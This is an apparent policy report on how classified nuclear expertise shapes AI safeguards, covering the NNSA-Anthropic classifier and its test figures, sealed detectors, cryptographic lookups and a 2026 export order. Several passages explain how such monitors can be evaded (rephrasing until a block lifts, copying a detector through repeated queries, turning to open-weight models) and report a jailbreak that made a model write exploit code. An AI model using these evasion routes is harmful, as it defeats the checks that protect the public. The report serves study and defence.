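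Eligible staff may not want a clearance. The nondisclosure agreement binds its signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. Holders also give up a good deal of privacy. Under the Department of Energy's *Security Acknowledgement* (2025), they must report legal action to change their name within three working days and, where required, submit a form about their spouse within 45 working days. The limits on speech may matter more to researchers. The ban on confirming published nuclear information may prevent a cleared researcher from correcting a mistake in a colleague's nuclear test questions, so a company could lose its best reviewer of unclassified nuclear tests by having that person cleared.

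Each additional cleared employee is another target for foreign spies. GAO (2026) noted that in 2023 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology from industry. AI companies already attract spies because their models are valuable, and staff who also know in which areas those models are dangerous would attract more.

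The hardest problem is that nobody else in the company can check a cleared employee's judgement. If the employee says that a safeguard must stay, colleagues who see it blocking students and reactor engineers cannot examine the evidence. The employee may have misread the transcript or be too cautious, and an honest mistake could persist for years. A company therefore needs at least two cleared people, ideally one who trains models and one who answers for the product. They can reduce the risk further by recording their reasons in a classified file that a successor can read. The company can also ask NNSA from time to time whether a safeguard is still needed, which the agency can often answer with a yes or no. Clearing hundreds of engineers would add little protection against such mistakes, and the department's rules would not allow it.

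## A shareable list of warning signs and the classifier built from it

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a safeguard based partly on NNSA's classified testing. NNSA had written a list of warning signs that the engineers building the safeguard were allowed to see, so they did not need to read the test results. They turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* calls the project the first of its kind. It still seems to be the only case where outsiders can trace the path from classified nuclear testing to a safeguard on a commercial product.

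### A list that engineers could read

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year before NNSA and Anthropic began working on mitigations together. If that year started with the first tests in April 2024, the joint work took about four months. NNSA contributed a list of risk indicators, which are topics or details that suggest a conversation is about developing weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA based the list on its red teaming and kept it at a classification level that the company's team could use.

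The list is not public. In WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* (October 2025), Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, described it as controlled but not classified. People without clearances can therefore work with it, although they cannot share it freely.

A list like this is easier to share than a finding because it describes conversations and not the model. It doesn't reveal which questions Claude answered, whether the answers were right, or even whether Claude failed. With the hypothetical model that gives dangerous help only with topic T, NNSA could list T among thirty other topics that would worry its experts in any model, and readers couldn't tell that T was the one that had caused trouble. The list would still show roughly where the experts see danger, so NNSA must have decided that this much disclosure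 was acceptable.

The same feature limits what engineers can do with the list. It doesn't identify weaknesses in the model, such as a tendency to give way in long conversations. Engineers can use the list to watch for dangerous conversations, but this doesn't change how the model behaves.

Indicators also have to be considered together. Suppose the government worried about glass-folding, the invented craft from an earlier example. Its list might include questions about the exact temperature at which a sheet folds without cracking and about how to buy a folding frame without attracting attention. A museum curator might ask the first question, but a user who asked both and then asked how to hide a kiln's heat would be much more worrying.

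### Building and checking the classifier

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams built the classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. Anthropic has not explained how it works internally, but developers commonly build such systems in one of two ways. They can include the list in written instructions that a language model uses to judge each conversation, or they can train a smaller model on many labelled examples. Written instructions are easier to revise, since they only need a paragraph edited when NNSA adds an indicator. A small trained model is cheaper to run on millions of conversations, but a new indicator requires new examples and more training.

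Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic (invented) prompts both to train and to test the classifier, which would suggest that the classifier is a trained model. Anthropic mentions using the prompts only for testing.

NNSA couldn't share its most realistic test material because of secrecy, nor could Anthropic because of user privacy. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts, and the company used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. The full set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. The company then refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

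In one round with the glass-folding list, Anthropic might write a prompt in which a student asks why early folders used copper frames, and label it benign. The classifier scores it as concerning because copper frames are on the list. If NNSA agrees that the question is harmless, the engineers learn that the classifier gives too much weight to copper frames. If NNSA's expert finds the question worrying, the engineers learn that their own label was wrong, and a little about where the experts draw the line.

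NNSA's labels on these prompts revealed less than labels on a model's answers would have, because an expert can call a question concerning even if it rests on a mistake. If a prompt asks about folding glass at 400 degrees and NNSA labels it concerning, the label doesn't reveal whether 400 degrees is correct. But several hundred labelled prompts together might reveal more than the list of warning signs does, so NNSA presumably had to review the whole collection as well as each prompt.

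### What the test scores imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. It labeled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts benign. Axios at first misreported this figure as the share of benign conversations mistaken for harmful ones, and later corrected its story. The distinction matters because a missed prompt may let someone work on a weapon unnoticed, while a false alarm may just inconvenience a student.

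Anthropic has not released the number of prompts of each kind, but its percentages are enough for an estimate. The counts and error ranges that follow are inferences from those percentages and not figures from Anthropic. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so all of its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These errors were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

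5.2% × *p* = 3.8%, so *p* ≈ 73%

If the total was just over 300, around 80 of the prompts were benign. The best whole-number fit is 12 misses among about 230 concerning prompts.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 3.7% would still have about a 5% chance (0.963⁸⁰) of making no mistakes on 80 benign prompts. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out any false positive rate below about 3.7%. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors. The detection rate is better supported because the test had more concerning prompts. Twelve misses in 230 are consistent with a true detection rate between about 91% and 97%.

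Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume that each prompt was an independent sample of the conversations the classifier would screen in use. Anthropic generated the prompts from a set of NNSA examples, so many may have been close variations on one another. Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds and has not said whether the published scores come from prompts its engineers had never used before. If the engineers had already tuned the classifier on those prompts, the scores overstate its performance.

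The overall accuracy of 96.2%, which became the headline figure, is the least informative of the three because it depends on the share of test prompts that were benign. A useless classifier that labeled every prompt concerning would have scored 73% on this test. If half the prompts had been benign, the same Anthropic classifier would have scored 97.4%.

Nobody has published what share of nuclear conversations with Claude are concerning in real use, but it must be far below 73%. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 nuclear conversations if one in 1,000 were concerning and the classifier detected 94.8% of those 100.

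| False positive rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,696 | 2.5% |

A perfect score on about 80 benign prompts is consistent with every row of the table. Anthropic took the lack of false positives to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to justify so much confidence, and the classifier did raise false alarms once it was in use.

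Whether a low share of correct flags matters depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. If a flag ended the conversation, the middle row would mean turning away 999 people with legitimate questions to stop 95. If a flag only sends the conversation to a second check, a person or another system has to review about 1,100 conversations out of 100,000, which is manageable. If the classifier produces a score, a developer with a good second check could even make it more sensitive by lowering the cut-off above which a conversation is flagged. This would probably catch some of the prompts that Anthropic's classifier missed, but it would also raise more false alarms. Anthropic has not published results for different cut-offs, so outsiders cannot judge that trade-off.

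### The classifier in use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had added the classifier to its safeguards as an experiment and was running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It did not disclose the percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. If the classifier runs on a tenth of conversations, it can catch at most a tenth of the concerning ones. Partial coverage works better against repeat users. If Anthropic picked conversations at random at that rate, a user who held 20 of them would have an 88% chance of having at least one checked.

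Real conversations were more varied than the invented ones. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic does not name the events, but they were presumably the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A test set written a few months earlier is unlikely to have included questions about them. The false positive rate can therefore change from week to week, and it may be highest when many people suddenly start discussing nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons.

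Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes each conversation separately and then summarizes groups of those summaries to reveal patterns across many conversations. Anthropic applies it to several flagged conversations together. A single question about what a bombed facility was for might look suspicious, but if the summary shows that the same user also asked about oil prices, ceasefire talks and the United Nations' reaction, the question is obviously about the news. This context allowed the system to identify the conversations as harmless.

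The same method could also make a conversation look worse. If a user spread a project over ten conversations, two or three that seemed only mildly suspicious on their own might be alarming when read together. However, the second step examines only what the classifier has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot find conversations that the classifier missed.

NNSA's role also seems to have changed once the classifier was running. During the test, NNSA experts checked the labels, but when the classifier flagged real conversations about the Middle East, Anthropic decided for itself that they were benign. Judging a conversation about the news takes no special knowledge, but it would be much harder to judge a technical conversation whose danger depended on a detail that only a weapons expert would recognize. Anthropic could invent a conversation with the same features and ask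 NNSA about it, much as it did for the test, but it has not said whether it does.

Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works outside the test came from its own red teamers. Some of them were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged their prompts. This was a fairer trial than one based on NNSA's examples because nobody had written the prompts with the classifier in mind. However, Anthropic did not report how many prompts the red teamers sent or how many the classifier missed, so the detection rate is unknown. The red teamers also were not trying to evade the classifier, as a careful adversary would, because they did not know about it.

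Anthropic reports that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but gives no figures. Anthropic could count false alarms by checking the flagged conversations. Counting misses would mean searching the unflagged ones, which takes far more work because concerning conversations are so rare. Under the table's assumptions, 20,000 unflagged nuclear conversations would include only about one miss. The searchers would also need to recognize it, and anyone checking a fix would face the same difficulty.

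Nuclear risk is less prominent in some of Anthropic's later publications. The company's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers its four priority categories of catastrophic risk, none of which is nuclear. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI models, and one concerns automated research. However, the framework that Anthropic published to comply with a California transparency law still covers nuclear and radiological threats.

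Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's safeguards for chemical and biological weapons than about its nuclear classifier. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's report describes real-time classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and manual vetting of customers who ask for an exemption. Anthropic appears to have published nothing comparable about the nuclear classifier since announcing it, so the classifier's current coverage and error rates are unknown.

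### Criticism from outside experts

In October 2025, WIRED reported that experts were divided over whether the classifier was useful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's models have presumably never been exposed to secret nuclear data. If a model gives NNSA's testers nothing dangerous, it may simply lack the knowledge, so the result does not show that the testers' questions were thorough. Khlaaf thought that such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge were together an inadequate basis for a classifier.

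Weapons experts can write down warning signs without testing a model, because they already know which steps are difficult and what a person attempting them would need to ask. Khlaaf's argument would be a serious problem if NNSA had instead compiled its list only from what Claude got right. Anthropic describes the list as "informed by" the red teaming, so it could draw on both the experts' existing knowledge and the tests. Outsiders can't tell how much came from each without the list or the test results, and Khlaaf's doubt about the thoroughness of the testing remains. This matters because a classifier built from a list may miss a topic that isn't on it.

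Khlaaf's point also raises the question of whether a model that has never seen a secret needs a filter. It may, because public information can add up to something the government wants to keep secret. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. A language model is trained on far more public text than Phillips had read, and it can combine that information for anyone who asks.

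A design on paper is still far from a weapon. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, say that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. They write that the main obstacle for such a group is generally considered to be getting the nuclear material, which is mostly kept in heavily guarded facilities. On this view, withholding knowledge adds only a little protection.

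The classifier may be more useful for detecting users who may be dangerous than for keeping information from them. Even if every fact a user asks for is in a library, asking for the right combination reveals an interest that a company or the police might want to know about. This is true even if the model has no secret knowledge and its answers are wrong. But someone has to follow up on the flags, and Anthropic's account of the classifier does not cover what the company does about a user whose conversations turn out to be dangerous.

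Anthropic told WIRED that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to get ahead of future risks. This reasonably answers the complaint that current models know too little to be dangerous. A company that waited for proof of danger would then need months to agree on a list, build a classifier and test it. NNSA's first tests were of Claude 3 Sonnet, and by February 2026 Anthropic's most capable released model was the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6. But the reply doesn't address the doubt about thoroughness, and a safeguard meant for future models needs a list that is kept up to date as they improve.

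Another expert worried that users have to trust whoever writes the list, because they cannot read it and so cannot know what might cause the classifier to flag them. If NNSA defined the indicators too broadly, a historian or a disarmament researcher could attract suspicion without finding out why. In principle, an agency could also add indicators for purposes other than safety, such as identifying critics of its policies.

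Anthropic's engineers can guard against this to some extent because they can read the list and see which conversations each indicator causes the classifier to flag. They would notice an indicator that had nothing to do with weapons, but they are less able to judge whether a technical one is necessary. If NNSA insists that an ordinary-sounding industrial process belongs on the list for classified reasons, the company can only take NNSA's word for it or refuse. The public is in a weaker position because it must trust both NNSA's judgement and Anthropic's willingness to challenge it.

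### Adoption by other companies

Anthropic intended other developers to copy the classifier and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. The forum's members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The software is probably the easy part, since most large developers already run classifiers on their traffic for other purposes. A company would also need approval to receive the list, which is controlled. It would then want NNSA to check the results, as the agency did for Anthropic, because a classifier that works well on Claude's conversations may do worse on another company's if the users differ, for example if more of them are engineers or write in languages other than English. Anthropic seems to have expected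 NNSA's involvement, since it described a safeguard that others would implement "in partnership with NNSA." Each company that adopted the classifier would therefore need time from the agency's experts.

No other company is publicly known to have adopted the classifier or built its own from NNSA's list. The Frontier Model Forum has a program on nuclear risks, and its page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the program's aim as developing a shared understanding of threats, tests and mitigations. The page links to Axios' report on the classifier as news, but doesn't mention any member using it. This is weak evidence that no member does, because the Forum releases material from the program only after experts have reviewed it for information that might help an attacker. A company might also keep its use of the classifier private so that potential adversaries don't learn it is watching for them.

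The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) summarizes workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum left out weapons design to avoid needing highly classified information, and instead asked whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Companies can discuss much of this without clearances.

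A good argument for this choice is that if getting nuclear material is the main obstacle for a terrorist group, protecting that material matters more than controlling what people can learn about weapons. The choice also lets every Forum member take part, including those with no connection to NNSA. But it does not replace NNSA's tests, because a state that already has nuclear material might still benefit from help designing a weapon.

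A classifier built from weapons indicators would be of limited use against the threats the Forum studied. Experts at the workshops worried mainly that a model could collect large amounts of scattered public information about a facility and draw conclusions from it. Someone planning a theft might ask about building plans, security equipment or a company's staff, and each question could equally be about a bank or an airport. The Forum noted that knowledge that is harmful by itself is hard to identify in this area, though it might be easier to identify in biology or chemistry. It mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard, with a link to Anthropic's account, and also suggested removing some information from models and reducing what nuclear operators publish.

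Secrecy also limits this approach, because much of the critical information about how facilities protect themselves is sensitive or classified. The Forum warned that without realistic details of threats and weaknesses, developers will struggle to design good tests or decide how much risk is too much. It plans to develop tests that use no sensitive information, and believes that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats to developers without revealing sensitive details. For now, because few people are expert in both AI and nuclear security, Lackner and Kara recommend regular, informal meetings between the two fields in which nobody is quoted by name.

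Even if every member of the Forum adopted the classifier, it would protect only models that companies run on their own computers. Lackner and Kara note that anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, can easily disable its safeguards. Conversations with a downloaded model also don't pass through the company's classifier. Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility for preventing theft and sabotage will fall on the people who guard nuclear facilities, whatever AI developers do.

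## Government-built tools that use secret knowledge without showing it

NNSA could give Anthropic a list of risk indicators because it had decided that people without clearances could safely read them. Some of what its experts know will never be safe for those people to read. The government can still use that knowledge to protect a commercial model by keeping it inside a tool or an order, so that the company sees only the effect.

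A sealed detector is a filter or classifier that contains classified information. People with clearances run it for the company. A cryptographic lookup lets the company check an item against a secret list that it cannot read, without showing the item to the people who keep the list. The government can also require a measure, such as blocking a subject, without giving its reasons.

| Form | Who holds the secret | What the company sees | Who answers for errors |
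|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed detector | Cleared operators at an agency or an approved private firm | An alert or a blocked message | The agency for what it put into the detector, the operator for how it runs |
| Cryptographic lookup | Whoever compiles the list, though several organizations may share the key that protects it | Match or no match | The compiler for wrong or missing entries, the company for what it does after a match |
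| Order without reasons | The agency that issues the order | The measure it must take | The company for carrying it out, the agency for whether it was justified |

The last column describes a sensible division of responsibility. In practice, a user who is wrongly blocked will complain to the company, which cannot explain the decision because it doesn't know the reason.

### What the Energy Department has built so far

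No public document appears to describe a sealed nuclear detector built by the Energy Department or its laboratories for AI developers. The 2025 classifier that Anthropic developed with NNSA and the laboratories is not sealed, because Anthropic's engineers can read the list it is based on.

The closest example of such a tool is a testing service for the electricity industry. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduces the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities and their suppliers can upload AI models that help run the power grid. The testbed attacks each model to measure how easily an adversary could manipulate it or extract private data from it. Mjölnir does not test models for weapons knowledge, but a nuclear service could work in a similar way if the laboratory kept its questions secret and returned only the results.

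NNSA has some money to build more tools. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million investment that began in December 2025. One of its three projects would let NNSA build and test AI models for nuclear security faster. Limited infrastructure now "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats." NNSA intends to develop capabilities that could detect or mitigate such threats, but it has not announced a tool for developers.

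Congress may ask for such a tool. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would direct NNSA to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI. The seven-year program would also help develop mitigation strategies, containment protocols and technical standards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give evaluators secure access to their systems. If a model generates any Restricted Data, the bill counts it as an "AI nuclear incident," as KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reported. Only someone who already knew the secret could recognize many of those incidents, so to notice them in everyday use, a company would need either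 cleared staff or a tool that can detect secrets without revealing them.

### Classified signatures on contractors' networks

In May 2011 the Pentagon began a cybersecurity pilot program that used classified signatures from the National Security Agency (NSA) to protect defense contractors. A signature is a pattern that identifies malicious code, such as a distinctive string of bytes. Internet providers that held the signatures could protect contractors without showing them the signatures. The providers quarantined malicious emails and redirected traffic bound for dangerous sites, according to ExecutiveGov.

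Officials were enthusiastic at first. Miles reported that August, in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, that Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn credited the pilot with stopping hundreds of attempted intrusions at about 20 companies. It had also revealed hundreds of signatures that they would not otherwise have seen.

A study that the Pentagon commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University was much less favorable. The Pentagon did not publish it, but the Washington Post obtained its findings. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) reports the study's finding that only two of the 52 incidents of malicious activity detected during the pilot were detected using NSA's data. The companies already had the information needed to catch the other 50. Lynn's much larger figure may count individual attempts, many of which could belong to one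 incident, but the public accounts don't settle this.

The result was poor partly because the signatures were old. The Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* describes the early ones as "stale when deployed." An attacker can change malicious code in minutes, so a signature loses value while officials arrange to share it.

Two in 52 is less than 4%, but the count does not measure how serious those two incidents were. A single theft of weapons plans might matter more than the other 50 combined. The researchers also found that the arrangement worked. They concluded that internet providers could be trusted with NSA's data, that the government did not have to monitor private networks directly, and that companies with weaker defenses stood to gain the most.

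The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over dealings with the providers in 2012, and a permanent program, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, followed in 2013. HSToday names AT&T, Lumen and Viasat among the providers. Any US-based organization could sign up with one of them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the program, and its *Detection and Prevention* stresses that customers were buying protection and "not a threat feed." Providers had to pass a rigorous accreditation before they received classified data. DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* lists blocking malicious domain names and filtering email among the services. CISA has since moved its own *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* to its archive of material that may no longer reflect current programs.

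A provider could send the government statistics on what the signatures had caught, but a DHS diagram marks this step as optional. If a provider sent none, the agency that wrote a signature might never learn that it had caught nothing or was blocking harmless email. Customers could not tell the agency either, because they had never seen the signature.

### A sealed detector for conversations

NNSA could build a sealed detector for AI by training a classifier on its actual test transcripts, including the experts' notes. A developer's engineers could never use that material. Cleared operators would run the classifier on an approved computer system. The developer would send them conversations and receive labels.

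The Pentagon's low count is weaker evidence against this idea than it seems. Defense contractors had security teams and commercial signatures, so NSA often told them what they already knew. AI developers have no comparable supply of weapons expertise, so they resemble the companies with immature defenses that Carnegie Mellon expected to benefit most. Staleness would also be less of a problem for weapons physics, which changes slowly, but a detector trained on last year's transcripts might not recognize the fast-changing ways people get around a model's safeguards.

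A bigger difficulty is that classifying a conversation requires judgement, whereas a provider can check mechanically whether a file matches a signature. A sealed detector for text would therefore raise false alarms, as Anthropic's classifier did when nuclear weapons were in the news. Anthropic could sort those out itself, but a developer with a sealed detector would have to send each disputed case back to the operators and wait.

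Privacy is also harder to protect. An AI developer would hand over private conversations, which Anthropic was unwilling to give NNSA during the 2025 project. A possible compromise, modeled on the cybersecurity programs, is for a private company with clearances to run the detector so that the government never sees the traffic. The developer could reduce exposure further by sending only conversations its own classifier had flagged.

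In the earlier example of 100,000 nuclear conversations, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate flagged 95 concerning conversations and 999 benign ones. If a sealed detector then examined those 1,094 and kept 90% of the concerning ones but only 5% of the benign ones, about 86 concerning and 50 benign conversations would remain. The share of correct flags would rise from 9% to 63%, and nearly 99% of the conversations would never leave the company. Like Anthropic's summaries, though, the detector could not recover concerning conversations that the first classifier had missed.

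The labels would also have to leave the classified system. Reviewers normally check what leaves such a system, but they could not read thousands of labels a day, so NNSA would need to approve an automatic release. It has a similar problem with its FireGuard wildfire alerts, which depend on analysts who work by hand across classification barriers, according to the Technology Modernization Fund. Another part of the $28.4 million is meant to automate data transfers between the systems.

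Even a one-word label reveals something about how the detector works. Anyone who could submit 10,000 invented prompts and record the labels could train a fairly good copy of the detector, which would contain some of the knowledge the seal was supposed to protect. If the detector visibly blocked messages, users could also reword a question until it got through and so learn which detail had triggered the block. NNSA could limit both risks by capping the number of checks and by reporting accounts instead of messages. The developer would then learn that a user deserved attention but not which of the user's questions had caused concern, and it would have to decide whether to suspend a customer on evidence it could not read.

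### A lookup in which neither side reads the other's data

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem much like NNSA's. They want to refuse orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but the lists used to screen orders have traditionally been public, so adding a newly discovered threat meant showing would-be attackers what to build. SecureDNA, a free screening system, addresses this problem. Customers also want their orders kept secret, because an order can reveal what a drug company is working on.

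*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) identifies the technique behind it as a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. The *Analysis* also notes that the key is divided among several computers, called keyservers, so that a thief would have to break into more than one. The technique depends on a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power someone used is practically impossible. In its standard form it goes like this:

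1. The people who compile the list turn each hazardous stretch of DNA into a number *h* and raise it to a secret power *k*. The database stores only the results, *h*ᵏ, from which nobody can work back to the DNA.
2. The DNA maker's software cuts an order into short overlapping stretches and turns each into a number *x*. It picks a random number *r* and sends *x*ʳ to the keyservers, which cannot recover *x* because they don't know *r*.
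3. The keyservers raise what they receive to the power *k* without any of them knowing *k*. If two servers held *k*₁ and *k*₂, which add up to *k*, each would apply its own part, and multiplying the two replies would give *x*ʳᵏ. SecureDNA uses a more flexible split, known as Shamir secret sharing, which can still work if some servers are offline.
4. The software undoes its own *r*, which leaves *x*ᵏ, and looks for that value in the database. A match means that the stretch is on the list.

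The DNA maker learns whether its order contains a hazard but cannot read the rest of the list. SecureDNA's servers receive only scrambled numbers. The process is automatic and runs in near real time.

The list is still vulnerable to guessing. Someone who suspects that a certain stretch of DNA is on it can order that stretch and see what happens, so SecureDNA limits how many checks each customer can make. The 2025 analysis found that the servers could not confirm whom they were communicating with, so an attacker who controlled one of them could get around the limits. The underlying cryptography was sound, and the flaw was in the ordinary engineering around it. SecureDNA has since adopted the corrected protocol that the researchers proposed, according to their slides on the *Analysis*.

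The same method would catch little in conversations with a language model, because it finds only exact matches. "How hot must glass be before it folds?" and "What temperature does glass-folding need?" mean the same thing but would produce unrelated numbers. DNA has a milder version of this problem, since different sequences can do the same job. SecureDNA's designers want to block the variants that they predict will work the same way, but nobody could list every way of asking a question, in every language, over any number of messages.

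A developer might get further by checking the model's answers. A second AI system could reduce each answer to a fixed form, such as "glass-folding, temperature, 412 degrees," and look that up. But a temperature might have only a thousand plausible values, whereas the shortest stretch of DNA that SecureDNA checks has 30 letters, which allows more than a billion billion combinations. An engineer could find the secret temperature by trying all thousand values in an afternoon, or within 100 days if limited to ten checks a day.

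A match would also amount to official confirmation that an answer was right, which the Energy Department forbids its cleared staff to give. NNSA could make a match less conclusive by adding decoys. If it listed nine false temperatures alongside each true one, a matching value would have a 10% chance of being correct, and blocking a few wrong answers would not harm users. The decoys would have to be as plausible as the true values, and NNSA would still have to judge whether narrowing a thousand values to ten revealed too much.

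More general cryptographic methods can run an entire classifier on data that its operator cannot read. They could in principle handle paraphrased text, though they need far more computing power than a simple lookup. Cryptography also doesn't prevent people from avoiding the screening altogether. The *Analysis* points out that a buyer can avoid SecureDNA by using a laboratory that doesn't screen or by purchasing a DNA synthesizer for less than $50,000. AI users can similarly avoid screening by using open-weight models.

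### Defending against a secret threat

Owners of American nuclear power plants must be able to defeat an attack whose full description is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, defines that attack in what it calls the design basis threat. This specifies how many attackers there could be, how well trained they are, and what weapons and tactics they could use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

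The public regulation describes the attackers in general terms, but plant security managers receive more specific requirements because they need them to plan a defense. The NRC protects many of these requirements as Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but restricted to people who have a need to know and have passed a background check. The government can withhold the intelligence behind the requirements, so a manager may know how many attackers the plant must be able to stop without knowing why the NRC chose that number.

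The system can raise standards across an entire industry, but slowly. In April 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered plants to defend against a tougher threat. Plants rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them all in October 2004, 18 months after the order.

The NRC tests the plants' new defenses itself through mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, which it has staged since 1991. Inspectors first spend a week at the plant touring the site, studying its written strategy and running tabletop drills to find realistic lines of attack. They then give the scenarios to a mock adversary force, according to an NRC paper on the inspections. The guards know that an attack is coming but not what form it will take. According to NRC (2013), only the attackers and the inspection team, which includes military advisers from US Special Operations Command, know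 the plan. The exercises ran over three days and nights, with different methods and targets, and each plant went through them every three years.

Their history is a good argument for testing. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules. Performance has since improved a great deal, but about 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year.

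The NRC may soon have less control over the exercises, because its commissioners decided in April 2026 that by 2028 the agency would observe exercises run by the plants. Lyman doubts the legal basis for this change, since Congress wrote NRC-run inspections into law in 2005, and he worries that plants will design attacks they can defeat. The exercises would be a much weaker test if the plants helped write the secret scenarios.

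This kind of standard would suit language models better than signatures or an exact lookup, because it describes an attacker and lets human testers choose the wording of the attack. For example, NNSA could require a model's safeguards to withstand a trained physicist with ten accounts and 200 hours. The company would not need to know which intelligence report those numbers came from. NNSA's experts would play the physicist and could rephrase their questions, change languages or spread a project over many conversations, as a real adversary would.

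The company would learn less from a failure than a power plant does, because it may not be allowed to read the conversation that defeated its model, whereas guards who lose a mock battle can see where the attackers got in. NNSA could partly solve this by having the same experts also attack harmless practice topics that the company had trained the model to refuse, and sharing those transcripts in full. Timing is also a problem, because a developer may release several models in a year, while a reactor changes little in three. NNSA already lacks the infrastructure to evaluate models quickly.

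### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The government has already restricted AI models without giving the developer a detailed explanation, though the concern was cybersecurity, not nuclear weapons. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls on both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a license before any foreign person could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

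In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, an administration official said that another company's report of a jailbreak had alarmed the government, which resorted to the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

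The matter was resolved quickly once the two sides reviewed the evidence together. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had an interest in presenting the original problem as minor. Whoever was right about the danger, the report changed how Anthropic could respond. With only the order, it had to withdraw the models to comply, but once it had the report, it fixed the specific fault in less than three weeks.

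A nuclear order might never reach that second stage, because the evidence could stay classified. A company told to block all of category C could not show that a narrower measure was enough.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistaken order. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the June decision, the criteria for reversing it and the name of whoever would decide. They offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary. A senior department official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown called the department's position novel because the department had long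 held in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A court can rule on the department's authority without seeing secret information, but judging whether the danger justified the order is harder without it.

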